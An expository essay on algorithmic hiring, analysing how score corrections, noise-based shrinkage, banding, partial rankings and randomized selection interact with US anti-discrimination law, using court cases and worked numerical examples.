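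A photograph of a face usually shows a person's sex, but most résumés don't indicate sexual orientation. A penalized hiring model would therefore have less information to distinguish gay applicants from straight ones, and might give most of its correction to the few who mention a gay organization. A straight man who listed the gay sports league he played in with his gay brother would then get extra points, while a gay applicant who mentioned no such group would get little help.

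### Does it matter when the correction happens?

Lohaus and colleagues conclude that some of these models commit disparate treatment, because courts can infer discrimination when an employer systematically treats similar people differently. Their critics could answer that an employer designing a new model, unlike New Haven, is not discarding results that people have already earned. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the city that he had studied for 8 to 13 hours a day and had spent more than $1,000 on materials and on paying a neighbor to record them. An employer that retrains its model before anyone applies does not disappoint applicants in this way.

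*Ricci* itself supports this distinction. The Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. It also described without criticism how New Haven's consultant included extra minority firefighters when studying the jobs, to keep the exams from unintentionally favoring white candidates. Joshua Kroll and his coauthors, whose work Lohaus and colleagues summarize, call building nondiscrimination into a model's original design "the safest path" for employers.

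An applicant also has no right to be evaluated by a particular model. If retraining from a new random starting point changes 7 percent of decisions, someone rejected by the corrected model can't easily prove that he would have passed an uncorrected one.

Jason Bent, a law professor, thinks the timing makes little difference. He argues that a builder who combines data on race with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the data isn't used after training. *Feeney* supports him to some extent, since an employer adds a penalty precisely because of its effect on a group. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Attorney General took a similar view of neutral criteria that an organization designs to help a particular group. Lohaus and colleagues reject Bent's blanket rule. They think the many fairness methods that try to make a model equally accurate for each group need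 not be disparate treatment.

Software also makes it hard to say what counts as "before." An employer might test 50 models on last year's applicants, see how many gay people each one passes, and choose the model with the result it wants. Or it might retrain its model each month in response to the previous month's results. Each new group of applicants faces a model that the employer designed in advance, but the employer has also reacted to results, as New Haven did.

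The problem the employer is trying to fix should therefore matter more than the date. If managers gave gay employees unfair reviews, the employer can stop using the reviews and train the model on sales figures instead. It may have needed data on sexual orientation to discover the problem, but it can defend the change as a better measure of everyone's work. Michael Selmi, another law professor, has suggested that New Haven would have had a stronger case if it had challenged how well its exam predicted performance. An employer that keeps the reviews and increases the penalty until enough gay applicants pass can't make that defense. It has chosen the result by group and would probably have to defend the model as affirmative action.

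## How do adjustments for uncertain scores work?

Score bonuses and fairness penalties change applicants' scores. An employer can instead keep the scores and stop treating small differences between them as meaningful. If a test can be off by three points, an applicant who scores 68 may be no better than one who scores 67, so the employer has little reason to interview the first and reject the second.

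### Why a score is an estimate

A screening model estimates something the employer can't observe, such as how well an applicant would sell shoes. Its estimates can be biased or noisy. A biased model underrates a whole group on average, perhaps because managers gave gay employees unfair reviews. A noisy model overrates some people and underrates others, so its errors average out to zero. The methods in this section deal mainly with noise.

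Scores are often noisier for people unlike those in the training data. Suppose a company trains a model on 920 straight and 80 gay employees, and only three of them ever worked at a gay community center. Three employees provide very little evidence about what that experience predicts, so the estimate of its effect could be far too high or far too low.

Human recruiters have the same problem. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) note in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that only one woman ran a top-40 French company between 2016 and 2020, so people hiring for such jobs had little practice in judging women. Error can also come from the applicants, if one group's test results vary more than another's. The paper calls unequal noise "implicit variance" when the employer doesn't know about it.

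### Unequal noise changes who passes

Unequal noise can favor one group even if both groups are equally good and the model is unbiased. Suppose true quality in each group follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model adds a random error to each person's true quality. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B. The scores then have these standard deviations:

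Group A: √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12

Group B: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 2, about 3.7 percent of group A and 7.9 percent of group B pass. Group B's scores are more spread out, so more of its members score far above average by luck. The average true quality of those who pass is 1.96 in group A and 1.32 in group B.

Tougher competition makes this worse. At a cutoff of 4, group B passes about 14 times as often as group A. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (Zhu and Ryzhov, 2022) analyzes this effect. When many people compete for one job, the winner comes from the extreme top of the scores, so even a tiny difference in spread can exclude one group almost completely.

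An employer that knows how noisy each group's scores are can correct for luck by shrinking the scores toward the mean:

expected quality = score × 1 / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error. The employer multiplies group A's scores by 0.8 and group B's by 0.5. With a cutoff of 1.5 on the shrunken scores, about 4.7 percent of group A and 1.7 percent of group B pass. The disadvantage has moved from group A to group B, since an applicant in group A now needs an original score of 1.875 and one in group B needs 3.

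The cutoffs of 2 and 1.5 pass different numbers of people. For a fairer comparison, suppose the groups are the same size and each rule passes 5.8 percent of all applicants:

| Rule | Group A passes | Group B passes | Average true quality of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, cutoff 2 | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1.52 |
| Equal pass rates | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Shrunken scores, cutoff 1.265 | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.63 |

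Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in a model like this one, equal pass rates always lead to better selections than the original scores do, unless the employer selects exactly half the applicants, when the results are the same. Under equal pass rates, some places go to people in group A whom the model measures more accurately, instead of to lucky high scorers in group B. This contradicts the usual assumption that an employer must sacrifice some quality to get equal pass rates.

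The proof assumes that both groups have the same distribution of true quality. To test what happens otherwise, the researchers took the grades of 384,977 people on an Indian university entrance exam, treated those grades as true quality, and added artificial noise. When the noise was much larger for women and few people could pass, equal pass rates improved the selection by up to about 30 percent. When the noise was similar for both sexes, equal pass rates made a small selection about 2 percent worse, because more men than women had very high grades.

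The benefit also depends on what happens after screening. If the employer interviews everyone who passes and learns their true quality, it can reject those whose scores were too high. In simulations of this process, equal pass rates at the screening stage helped most when the employer interviewed only a few more people than it planned to hire. When it interviewed somewhat more, equal pass rates could do harm, but of no more than 2 percent.

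*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, covers the bottom row of the table. It shows that an employer who shrinks scores correctly and has few places to fill will select too few people from the group with noisier scores. Requiring equal pass rates then somewhat lowers the quality of those selected, though the paper proves a limit on the loss. The idea goes back to the economist Edmund Phelps, who used it to explain racial wage gaps. If employers can judge one group's productivity less accurately, they will pay its high scorers less than equally high scorers from another group.

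We can't tell which group unequal noise hurts until we know what kind of score the employer uses. Emelianov and colleagues think shrunken scores apply when an employer has too little data about a minority. Many screening models probably produce such scores, because a model trained to minimize prediction errors will keep its predictions close to the average when the evidence is weak. The best applicants from a small group then get scores near the average and miss the cutoff.

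### Banding

Banding treats scores as equal if they differ by less than the test's measurement error. To find that error, psychologists use the standard error of measurement:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91 has a standard error of measurement of 3 points.

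When an employer compares two applicants, both scores contain errors, so the band has to be wider than the error in one score. A common choice is

band width = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For this test the band is about 8.3 points wide. If the top applicant scores 95, everyone with at least 86.7 counts as equally good, and the employer chooses among them at random or by another criterion, such as experience. An employer using a fixed band works through everyone in it before considering anyone below it, while one using a sliding band moves it down whenever the top scorer is hired.

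Banding still draws a sharp line. The employer treats 87 as equal to 95 but 86 as lower, although it has no good reason to think an applicant with 87 is better than one with 86. The usual formula also assumes the same error for everyone, so if the test is noisier for one group, the band will be too narrow for that group and too wide for the others. Banding also cannot remove bias, so if a model underrates every gay applicant by ten points, an 8.3-point band will not make up the difference.

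### Partial rankings

Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) propose a more flexible method in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*. They give each applicant a score range and rank two applicants only when their ranges don't overlap. Applicant A ranks above applicant B if

lowest plausible score of A > highest plausible score of B

The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unordered.

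In their example, three applicants with scores of 82, 68 and 67 compete for two interviews, and each score is accurate to within 3 points. The first applicant's range (79–85) is above the other two, but those ranges (65–71 and 64–70) overlap, so nobody can tell which of those two applicants is better. An ordinary ranking would always give the second interview to the applicant with 68.

An employer using a partial ranking first selects the applicants whom nobody outranks. If there are more of them than places, it picks among them at random. Here the applicant who scored 82 gets the first interview. Neither of the other two outranks the other, so each has a 50 percent chance of getting the second.

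Ranges can differ in width. In another example, a model gives Max, a nonbinary applicant, a wide range of 80–90 because the training data included few nonbinary people. Adam's range is 85–87 and Trisha's is 92–95. Trisha outranks both, but Max's and Adam's ranges overlap. If the employer ranked people by the middle of their ranges, Adam would beat Max 86 to 85. With a partial ranking, they have an equal chance at the next place.

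A wide range can also hurt the person who has it. If Max's range were 83–93, its midpoint of 88 would put Max ahead of Adam in an ordinary ranking, but the partial ranking would still not rank either above the other. Salem and colleagues illustrate this with invented score distributions, in which using ranges sometimes helps the underrepresented group and sometimes the majority. They consider this a strength because the method does not impose a quota.

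One suggestion in the paper is to make the width of a range proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people from the applicant's group in the training data. In a linear model with independent errors of equal size, the uncertainty in the model's estimates falls at this rate. For the company with 920 straight and 80 gay employees, a gay applicant's range would be √(920/80), or about 3.4, times as wide as a straight applicant's. If the ranges for straight applicants extend 2 points in each direction, those for gay applicants extend about 6.8.

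The formula covers only uncertainty about the average pattern, which the trainer can estimate more precisely with more data. Individuals still depart from that pattern for reasons that don't appear on a résumé, so Salem and colleagues suggest a minimum width for everyone. Setting widths by group also requires the employer to know each applicant's group, which creates both a legal and a practical problem.

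The overlap rule also requires a larger gap between scores than banding does at the same level of confidence. If the standard error of measurement is 3 points, a 95 percent range extends about 5.9 points in each direction, so two applicants must be almost 12 points apart before one outranks the other. Banding separates them at 8.3 points. An employer that uses 95 percent ranges will therefore treat some pairs as tied even though it has good evidence that one applicant is better.

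### The job-seeker case study

Salem and colleagues show how the method handles bias using a dataset of job seekers from Aspiring Minds, a company that tests job skills. They use computer science test scores as a stand-in for ability, and these scores had similar distributions for men and women. But a linear regression that included sex gave women scores 16.95 points lower than men whose other attributes were the same.

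The researchers regard this gap as a bias the employer should correct, but that reading is debatable. An ordinary regression that includes sex reproduces each sex's average in its training data, where women averaged 455.30 and men 478.05, a slightly larger gap than in the full dataset. This pattern is real in the training data, but whether it is an error depends on whether the men and women were equally able, which can't be determined from test scores alone.

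The published paper corrects the scores one group at a time:

corrected score = (σ_y / σ_ŷ) × (ŷ − μ_ŷ) + μ_y

Here ŷ is an applicant's predicted score, μ_ŷ and σ_ŷ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's predicted scores, and μ_y and σ_y are those of its true scores. Suppose women's predicted scores average 440 with a standard deviation of 20, but their true scores average 455 with a standard deviation of 40. A woman with a predicted score of 460 is one standard deviation above the predicted average, so her corrected score is 495, one standard deviation above the true average. The employer then adds a range of ±λσ, where σ measures the remaining errors and λ reflects how cautious the employer wants to be. If σ is 30 and λ is 1, her range is 465 to 525.

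In a preprint from February 2022, Salem, Desai and Gupta describe a different correction for the same data. It assumes that the model divides each woman's true ability by an unknown factor. To estimate the factor, the researchers converted the 16.95-point gap into a percentage for a fairly low-scoring woman and a fairly high-scoring one, half a standard deviation below and above the mean. A woman who scores s then gets the range

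[s × β_low, s × β_high]

For example, a gap of 16.95 points is about 4.2 percent of a score of 400 and 3.4 percent of a score of 500. If those were the two factors, a woman with a score of 450 would get a range of about 465–469, which doesn't include her original score. The correction works mainly as a bonus for women, with a little uncertainty added, so it resembles banding much less than the 82, 68 and 67 example does.

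According to the preprint, this method reduced gender bias more than a simpler algorithm that also used sex. Half a standard deviation was a compromise, meant to keep the ranges wide enough to offset the bias but narrow enough to rank most people. Another employer could reasonably choose a different value and interview different applicants.

The same idea works when an employer has to accept or reject each applicant on arrival and can't reverse the decision. *Secretary Problems with Biased Evaluations Using Partial Ordinal Information* (2023) examines this situation and presents a method that replaces numerical scores with a partial ranking.

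### Ranges on a real hiring platform

In *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues tested how certain the rankings were on a widely used hiring platform. They couldn't look inside the platform's scoring system, so they repeatedly hid random parts of each applicant's profile and rescored it, which gave each applicant a spread of scores. They then simulated many rankings by drawing one score at random for each applicant from their spread. This gave every applicant an average rank and a probability for each possible rank.

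They assumed a pool of 1,000 applicants for each job and a recruiter who looks at 50. Most applicants were indistinguishable because their possible ranks overlapped. Across the 16 job listings tested, the top 50 by average rank typically shared only about 13 people with the top 50 by ordinary score. The overlap was 41 people for a pharmaceutical warehouse job and zero for a business development job.

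These results suggest that small details of a profile can determine who gets seen. They don't establish that the new lists are better, because hiding part of a profile measures how sensitive a score is to missing information, not how well it predicts job performance. However, when the researchers invented applicants with known true ranks and added noise to their scores, average ranks recovered the true order more accurately than single scores.

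### When does it make sense to pick at random?

Some research funders award grants by lottery, though many people would find it strange to give out interviews that way. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using lotteries for some grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Most funders that use lotteries reject the proposals below a quality threshold and draw at random from the rest. The Swiss foundation calculates a range for each proposal, funds those whose whole range lies above a provisional funding line, and draws at random from those whose ranges cross it.

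In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) criticize both methods. Drawing at random from everyone above a threshold can reject a clearly better proposal and fund a worse one. If a funder trusts a full statistical model of its data, as the Swiss method assumes, it doesn't need a lottery. They prove that some fixed choice always does at least as well on average, whatever the funder values.

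If the standard error of each score is 3 points and the employer knows nothing else about the applicants with 68 and 67, choosing the one with 68 gets the better applicant about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Similarly, an employer that knows the size of the errors in groups A and B will get the best people on average by ranking applicants by their shrunken scores.

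The argument for a lottery depends on not trusting these probabilities. Goldberg and colleagues consider a decision-maker who believes the ranges but can't say which values within them are more likely. If such an employer always picks the applicant with 68, it may be wrong every time. A coin toss gives it a 50 percent chance of being right, no matter which applicant is better.

Their method, MERIT, extends this reasoning to large pools. It sets the lottery's odds to maximize the expected number of top candidates selected in the worst case among all complete rankings consistent with the ranges. It never selects an applicant over someone with a clearly higher range. In tests based on Swiss grant reviews and two machine learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods when a standard model of reviewer error was correct, and considerably better in the worst case. It can handle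 more than 10,000 candidates in under five minutes on a laptop.

A lottery may be wasteful when a vendor has years of performance data and knows its model's errors well. An employer has a better reason to randomize when it uses a new model on kinds of applicants it has rarely hired before. But a worst-case guarantee depends on the accuracy of the ranges, and if they are biased against a group, MERIT's lottery will be biased too.

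### What wide ranges cost

If the scores of 82, 68 and 67 were accurate only to within 10 points, their ranges would be 72–92, 58–78 and 57–77, and all three would overlap. If the employer then chose two of the three applicants at random for interviews, the applicant with 82 would miss out one time in three, despite very probably being the best. An employer that makes its ranges wide enough to avoid every possible mistake ends up choosing at random.

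An employer could also manipulate the results by trying several widths and keeping the one that selects the people it wants. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that two sound methods can produce different ranges and select different people, and that a court might have to decide which is more valid.

They also warn that ranges may harm the people they are supposed to help. If applicants from underrepresented groups have visibly wider ranges, a cautious hiring committee may see them as risky and reject them. Nair and colleagues heard a similar concern when they showed a prototype to about 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers. The prototype listed the applicants with the most uncertain scores in a separate table, and one participant said recruiters might blame the applicant for the model's uncertainty. The researchers suggested combining the two tables.

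An employer can avoid some of these drawbacks by collecting more evidence about the applicants it can't rank. It could give them a work sample test, or have several interviewers score each of them independently and discuss their disagreements until the ranges narrow. This takes time, and the recruiters in the focus group said they had little of it. But it takes much less time than interviewing everyone, because the employer can use the ranges to choose the applicants for whom another hour of assessment is most likely to change the decision.

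## Can scores be adjusted for uncertainty without using protected attributes?

Salem and colleagues give an example in which Max gets a wider range than Adam because the model was trained on few nonbinary people. The example is meant to show that an employer can allow for uncertainty without discriminating by gender, and a footnote cites *Bostock* as protecting gender identity. But the employer has to look up Max's gender identity to set the range, so *Bostock* may forbid this method.

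### One score, two ranges

Suppose Max and Adam both score 85, and the employer extends each range above and below the score by

50 / √n

Here n is the number of people in the training data who share the applicant's recorded gender identity. The data include 100 nonbinary people and 2,500 men, so Max's range is 85 ± 5, or 80–90, and Adam's is 85 ± 1, or 84–86. If the employer interviews everyone whose range reaches a cutoff of 88, Max gets an interview and Adam does not. If Adam's record had listed him as nonbinary, he would have got an interview too.

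The employer could have produced this result without any ranges. An applicant's range reaches 88 if

score + 50 / √n ≥ 88

A nonbinary applicant therefore needs a score of at least 83, and a man needs at least 87. The formula in effect sets a separate cutoff for each group, which the score-adjustment ban forbids if the employer bases them on sex. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) consider group-specific cutoffs on employment tests to be the race norming that Congress outlawed in 1991.

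Dropping the cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the employer has one interview to give, and a third applicant, Ben, is a man who scores 90. Ben's range is 89–91, so he outranks Adam, whose range ends at 86, but not Max, whose range ends at 90. The employer tosses a coin between Ben and Max, so Max has a 50 percent chance of an interview. Adam has none, although he and Max have the same score.

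The employer might argue that it widened Max's range because it had little data, not because of Max's gender identity. But it grouped its data by gender identity when counting it. The employer in *Manhart* similarly claimed to base its pension charges on longevity, and lost because it had used only sex to predict longevity.

### Is the difference "because of sex"?

Adam's Title VII claim is harder than it looks. *Bostock*'s comparison for transgender employees changes only the sex Adam was identified as at birth, which makes him a transgender man. If the employer still records him as a man, his range is 84–86 and he misses the cutoff. If we instead imagine him as a woman, his range depends on how many women are in the data, and with 2,500 women it would also be 84–86. On this strict reading, Adam's sex is not a but-for cause of his rejection.

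So the example may be lawful under *Bostock*, but only because of the gap that would also let the employer reject Max for being nonbinary. This defense is also risky, because a judge could treat a field with the entries "man," "woman" and "nonbinary" as a record of sex, or could read *Bostock* as a general ban on gender identity discrimination. Adam might also have a claim under a state law that explicitly protects gender identity.

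The method fails more clearly when the employer applies it to men and women. If the data include 400 women, a woman's range extends 2.5 points above and below her score. With a cutoff of 87, a woman who scores 85 gets an interview but a man with the same score does not, so his sex is a but-for cause of his rejection.

It also fails for sexual orientation. With 80 gay and 920 straight people in the data, the ranges extend about 5.6 points for gay people and 1.6 points for straight people. If the cutoff is 88, a gay man who scores 85 passes and a straight woman with the same score fails. She would have passed if she had been a man attracted to men.

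People with wide ranges could also sue if a cautious employer interviewed only applicants whose whole range lies above, say, 82. Adam would qualify with a range of 84–86, but Max would not with a range of 80–90. The same formula would now disadvantage Max, again because of a recorded gender identity.

### The argument for group-based ranges

Salem and colleagues argue that ranges aren't quotas. That is a good answer to an objection about fixed numbers, but it doesn't address Adam's objection to his own rejection. The ban on score adjustment also doesn't mention quotas.

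They also distinguish ranges from normalizing, which means transforming each group's scores until the groups' distributions look alike. Normalizing still ranks everybody, while ranges leave some applicants unordered. But an employer can violate the ban without normalizing scores. Judge Richard Posner, in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), gave two examples of race norming. In one, an employer raises Black applicants' average score from 100 to 110 to match the white average. In the other, it adds 10 points to every Black applicant's score, whatever the averages are. Group-based ranges resemble the second example, since being nonbinary is worth four points to an applicant near the cutoff.

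Another defense relies on *Johnson*, which allowed an employer to consider sex as one factor among several when it promoted Diane Joyce. Ho and Xiang doubt that this argument can protect an algorithm. A model with hundreds of features always uses a protected attribute as one among many, so the argument would permit almost any use of it. They cite *Gratz v. Bollinger*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale, even though the university also considered grades, test scores, essays and many other factors. Ho and Xiang write mainly about constitutional limits on governments, but the objection is at least as strong under the score-adjustment ban, which makes no exception for small adjustments.

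Salem and colleagues believe that ranges treat applicants as individuals rather than numbers. That is true of a range based on one person's record, but the formula gives every nonbinary applicant the same 5 points, even one who has held the same jobs as most of the men in the data. Salem and colleagues criticize other models of bias for assuming, for example, that every Asian lesbian under 50 has had the same experience, but their own formula is open to the same criticism.

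The formula also fits poorly with affirmative action, which they expect most employers to rely on. An affirmative action plan has to correct an imbalance in the workforce, but the formula widens a group's range whenever the group is small. Nonbinary people make up almost 4 percent of the records in the example, which may be more than their share of qualified workers, so the employer could have little data about them and still have no imbalance to correct.

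Their argument about timing is better. An employer can choose its ranges before anyone applies, and nobody can study for a screening model as New Haven's firefighters did for their exam. These differences help an employer distinguish its case from *Ricci*, but the ban on different cutoffs still applies whether the employer sets them before or after the test.

Salem and colleagues limit their conclusion to employers that are already allowed to use protected information, perhaps under a valid affirmative action plan. They argue that the court decisions on banding can guide these employers, but they do not discuss the score-adjustment ban, which is the most direct obstacle to their method.

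### Having a vendor compute the ranges

Salem and colleagues suggest that a vendor could keep the protected information and send the employer only the ranges or only the partial ranking. This would partly protect applicants' privacy, but the decisions would still depend on gender identity.

In the example, the employer could work out each applicant's gender identity from the ranges, because every 10-point range belongs to a nonbinary applicant and every 2-point range belongs to a man. If the vendor sent only a ranking, the employer could no longer do this, but changing Adam's recorded gender identity would still change his place in the ranking. The employer with the application form in *Bostock* didn't know its applicants' sex either, and the Court still considered its rule discriminatory.

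An employer that knowingly buys group-based ranges has chosen to let the attribute affect its decisions. If the vendor hid its method, Adam would find it harder to prove that the employer intended to discriminate. He might then sue the vendor as the employer's agent, as the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are trying to do.

A vendor can more safely use protected information to check its work. It could measure the size of its errors for each group, choose one range width for all applicants and discard the group data before anyone applies. Adam's range would then be the same whatever his record listed. The vendor would still need a reason for choosing that width other than how many people it wanted to pass from each group.

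### What the banding cases decided

Courts have approved several ways of ignoring small differences between scores. Salem and colleagues rely on these cases but acknowledge that the bands had the same width for everyone and the ranges were centered on the original scores. The cases also differ in whether the employer considered race when choosing among people in the same band.

In *Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (1983), the Second Circuit accepted a plan that grouped candidates into zones based on the test's likely measurement error. It reasoned that small differences in score are very weak evidence of who is the better candidate. The court saw strict ranking as the main cause of the test's adverse impact, and zones as a more valid way to use the scores. Congress passed the score-adjustment ban eight years later.

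The most detailed example is the San Francisco police department's plan, which Chief Judge Wallace described in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992). The city had admitted past discrimination, and a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, set goals for promoting women and minorities. The city first tried reweighting the parts of an exam after seeing the results, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that this discriminated by race and sex. The city then gave new exams in 1989, but these also had an adverse impact on minority candidates.

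This time the city proposed bands. It multiplied the standard error of measurement by 1.96, which gave a band of 4 points for the sergeant's exam and 5.48 points for the assistant inspector's. The sergeant's band covered 52 of 747 candidates. The city left out the usual factor of √2, which would have widened the sergeant's band to about 5.7 points.

The police union objected that the higher scorer is still more likely than not to be the better candidate. That is correct if the employer knows nothing else about the two people. But after two and a half days of expert testimony, the trial court found that bands were at least about as valid as strict ranking, because the city could also consider qualities that the exam didn't measure. The Ninth Circuit accepted this finding.

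The union also argued that the new score-adjustment ban prohibited the bands, but it first raised the point in its reply brief. Wallace did not decide the argument, holding that the union had waived it.

The Seventh Circuit was the first appeals court to decide whether banding violates the ban on race norming. Chicago's fire department had grouped the scores on its promotion exams into bands, so a Black firefighter with 92 and a white firefighter with 93 could count as equal. Richard Temple, a white firefighter, called this race norming. Judge Posner concluded that bands are not race norming in themselves. He compared them to the letter grades that schools use in place of exact percentages. A student with 90 gains by getting the same A as a student with 100, while a student with 89 loses by getting a B. Posner saw no reason to expect bands to favor one group.

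But Posner added that using bands would be race norming if an employer adopted them "in order to make lower black scores seem higher." He did not examine why Chicago had adopted its bands, so the case gives employers little guidance on how to prove a lawful purpose. It does suggest that they should measure their test's error before they see how each group performs.

San Francisco's plan might fail this test. The city proposed bands after seeing the results, and it wanted to promote more minority officers than strict ranking would have allowed. *Ricci* has since made it even riskier for an employer to choose a scoring rule for its effect on a group.

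Judge Campbell's opinion in *Boston Police Superior Officers Federation v. City of Boston* (1998) supports banding less than later citations suggest. The Boston police promoted Rafael Ruiz, a Black sergeant who scored 88, ahead of white sergeants who scored 89, because the department believed a consent decree required it. It did not use bands to select anyone. Posner nonetheless lists the case among those that upheld banding, and Salem and colleagues also cite it.

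Three of the white sergeants sued under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, not Title VII. An expert testified that candidates within three points of each other were equally qualified, and nobody contradicted him. Campbell used this testimony to show that the promotion had given Ruiz only a small advantage. The case therefore supports the view that a one-point difference means little, but the court did not consider the score-adjustment ban.

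The best precedent for a score range that ignores protected attributes comes from a case that Black and Hispanic applicants won. Massachusetts used a written exam to rank people who wanted to become firefighters. In 2004, cities hired 3.2 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants who took it and about 10 percent of the other applicants. Scores correlated only weakly with job performance, between 0.2 and 0.3. The applicants' expert testified that there was no real difference between scores of 92 and 100. The state's expert thought he was "about right," though the margin might be closer to six points.

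In *Bradley v. City of Lynn* (2006), Judge Patti Saris ruled that the state had not justified ranking applicants by single-point differences in their scores. She added that treating scores within eight points of each other as equal would have reduced the adverse impact without anyone considering race. Salem and colleagues cite a December 2005 order in which, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court only refused to end the case before trial. The trial decision supports their argument for uniform bands much better.

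Saris did not have to decide whether Massachusetts law allowed bands. The Massachusetts Civil Service Commission (2009) noted that the state ranked candidates from its October 2008 police promotion exams by raw score and had still not proposed a rule on banding. The commission had to decide whether a department "bypasses" an officer under state law if it promotes someone with a lower score in the same band.

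A cutoff score can be unlawful even if it applies to everyone. Chicago used a single cutoff of 89 on an exam for new firefighters. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, a judge found in 2005 that this number had no statistical basis and had an adverse impact on Black applicants. An employer that uses the same score range for everyone therefore needs evidence to support the range's width as well as the test itself.

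### Choosing within a band

An employer that treats a band of applicants as equal still has to choose among them. San Francisco first planned to promote every minority officer in a band before any white officer. The trial court rejected this plan but approved a second one, which considered race along with professional conduct, education, and training and experience. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, relying on the city's history of discrimination and the goals in its consent decree.

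Suppose an employer with an eight-point band interviews the gay applicants in it first. A gay man who scored 87 then gets an interview before a straight woman who scored 95, just as he would if the employer had added more than eight points to his score. The employer can argue that it didn't violate the score-adjustment ban because it changed no scores. But the woman has a disparate treatment claim whether or not the ban applies, because she would have been interviewed first if she had been a man attracted to men.

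The employer would need to defend this preference as affirmative action. The band would help it argue that the preference does little harm, as the expert's testimony did in Boston, but the employer would still need separate evidence of the manifest imbalance that *Johnson* also requires. If the employer instead chose by experience or at random, it would not need an affirmative action defense.

### Ranges without the attribute

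An employer can set ranges in several ways without recording anyone's gender identity. To compare these methods, imagine four applicants who all score 85 when the cutoff is 88. Max is nonbinary and has worked at an LGBTQ health clinic. Robin is also nonbinary but has sold shoes, as most people in the training data have. Adam is a man who has sold shoes, and Lee is a man who has worked on sheep farms.

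| How the employer sets the width | Whose range reaches 88 |
|---|---|
| Recorded gender identity | Max and Robin |
| 1 point in each direction for everyone | Nobody |
| 5 points in each direction for everyone | All four |
| Size of the applicant's résumé cluster | Max |
| Number of similar past employees | Max and Lee |
| Disagreement among raters | Anyone whose ratings vary enough |

The table is based on the assumptions that the clinic workers form a cluster of 100 people, that Lee resembles 25 past employees, and that the clustering program has put him in the main cluster.

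#### One width for everyone

Salem and colleagues consider a common width based on the largest group. This gives everyone a range of 84–86, so nobody passes. They concede this width may be too narrow for the smaller group. An employer that ignored groups would get almost the same width, since 50/√2600 is about 0.98.

A wider range of 80–90 lets all four through and has the same effect as lowering the cutoff to 83 for everyone. It helps nonbinary applicants with uncertain scores, but if most applicants are men, it will mainly help men. It also ignores the employer's knowledge that Adam's score is accurate to within a point.

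A width that is the same for every applicant cannot act as a proxy for a protected attribute. But an employer that chose the width to pass enough nonbinary people would have the kind of purpose that Posner warned about.

Like ordinary banding, a common width wrongly treats every score as equally reliable. Ho and Xiang describe a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. The number predicts performance well for most applicants but hardly at all for minority students, who may have avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. A model without information about race can't learn this difference, and a common width would not correct for it.

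#### Widths from clusters

A clustering program groups applicants with similar résumés. The employer can then give wider score ranges to applicants in smaller clusters without asking about gender identity. This method may still use gender identity indirectly, depending on who is in each cluster.

Suppose the clinic cluster has 100 people, 70 of them nonbinary, and the main cluster has the other 2,500 people in the data, 30 of them nonbinary. The program then gives wide ranges to 70 percent of nonbinary people and 1.2 percent of men, so it has largely reconstructed the attribute. If the small cluster had instead contained 100 military veterans, 4 of them nonbinary, about 4 percent of each group would have received a wide range.

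This can happen because other features may reveal a person's group. Lohaus and colleagues summarize an argument by Zachary Lipton and his coauthors, which we can apply to ranges. Let x be everything on the résumé and s the protected attribute. If s can be worked out from x by some rule g, then

width(x, s) = width(x, g(x))

The employer can therefore use the right-hand side to give everyone the same range as before without recording s. Real résumés seldom reveal gender identity so reliably, which limits how closely a program can copy the original ranges.

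An employer that used the clinic cluster by accident would have a good defense against a disparate treatment claim, because nobody chose it for its link to gender identity. But an employer that tested 20 clustering programs and picked the one that best separated nonbinary people would have deliberately chosen a stand-in for gender identity.

The builder could also transform the résumé data to remove as much information about gender identity as possible before clustering it. Lohaus and colleagues found that fairness penalties often lead a network to rebuild a protected attribute. They do not expect methods that remove information about the attribute to cause the same problem in the network's final layer, but they leave open whether it occurs in earlier layers. They also note that these methods usually lose more accuracy. The builder would also need to know the gender identities of the people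 in the training data. In the example, removing information about gender identity could break up the clinic cluster and leave Max with a narrow range.

#### Widths from similar records

The employer could instead count how many past employees resemble each applicant. If Max resembles 100 of them, the formula gives him a range of 80–90. Lee resembles 25, so his range is 75–95. Robin and Adam each resemble thousands of people who have sold shoes, so both get narrow ranges.

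This fits the reason for using ranges better than gender identity does, because the model has little data on clinics and sheep farms and a lot on shoe shops. Lee gets the benefit of the doubt even though he is a man, and Robin gets no special treatment for being nonbinary.

But the width depends on how "similar" is defined. If the program compares pronouns, a résumé with "they/them" will resemble few others, and the width will again depend largely on gender identity. If it compares only work experience and skills, the employer can explain why a difference matters to the job. Max's work at an LGBTQ clinic may still reveal something about Max's identity, so an auditor should replace "LGBTQ health clinic" with "health clinic" and see whether the range changes. If it does, the employer needs to explain what the model learned from the label that it couldn't learn from the duties.

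The formula also produces ranges that are too wide to be useful for very unusual people. Someone who resembles only one past employee would get a range of 35–135. The employer could cap the width of the range or ask for more evidence about that person.

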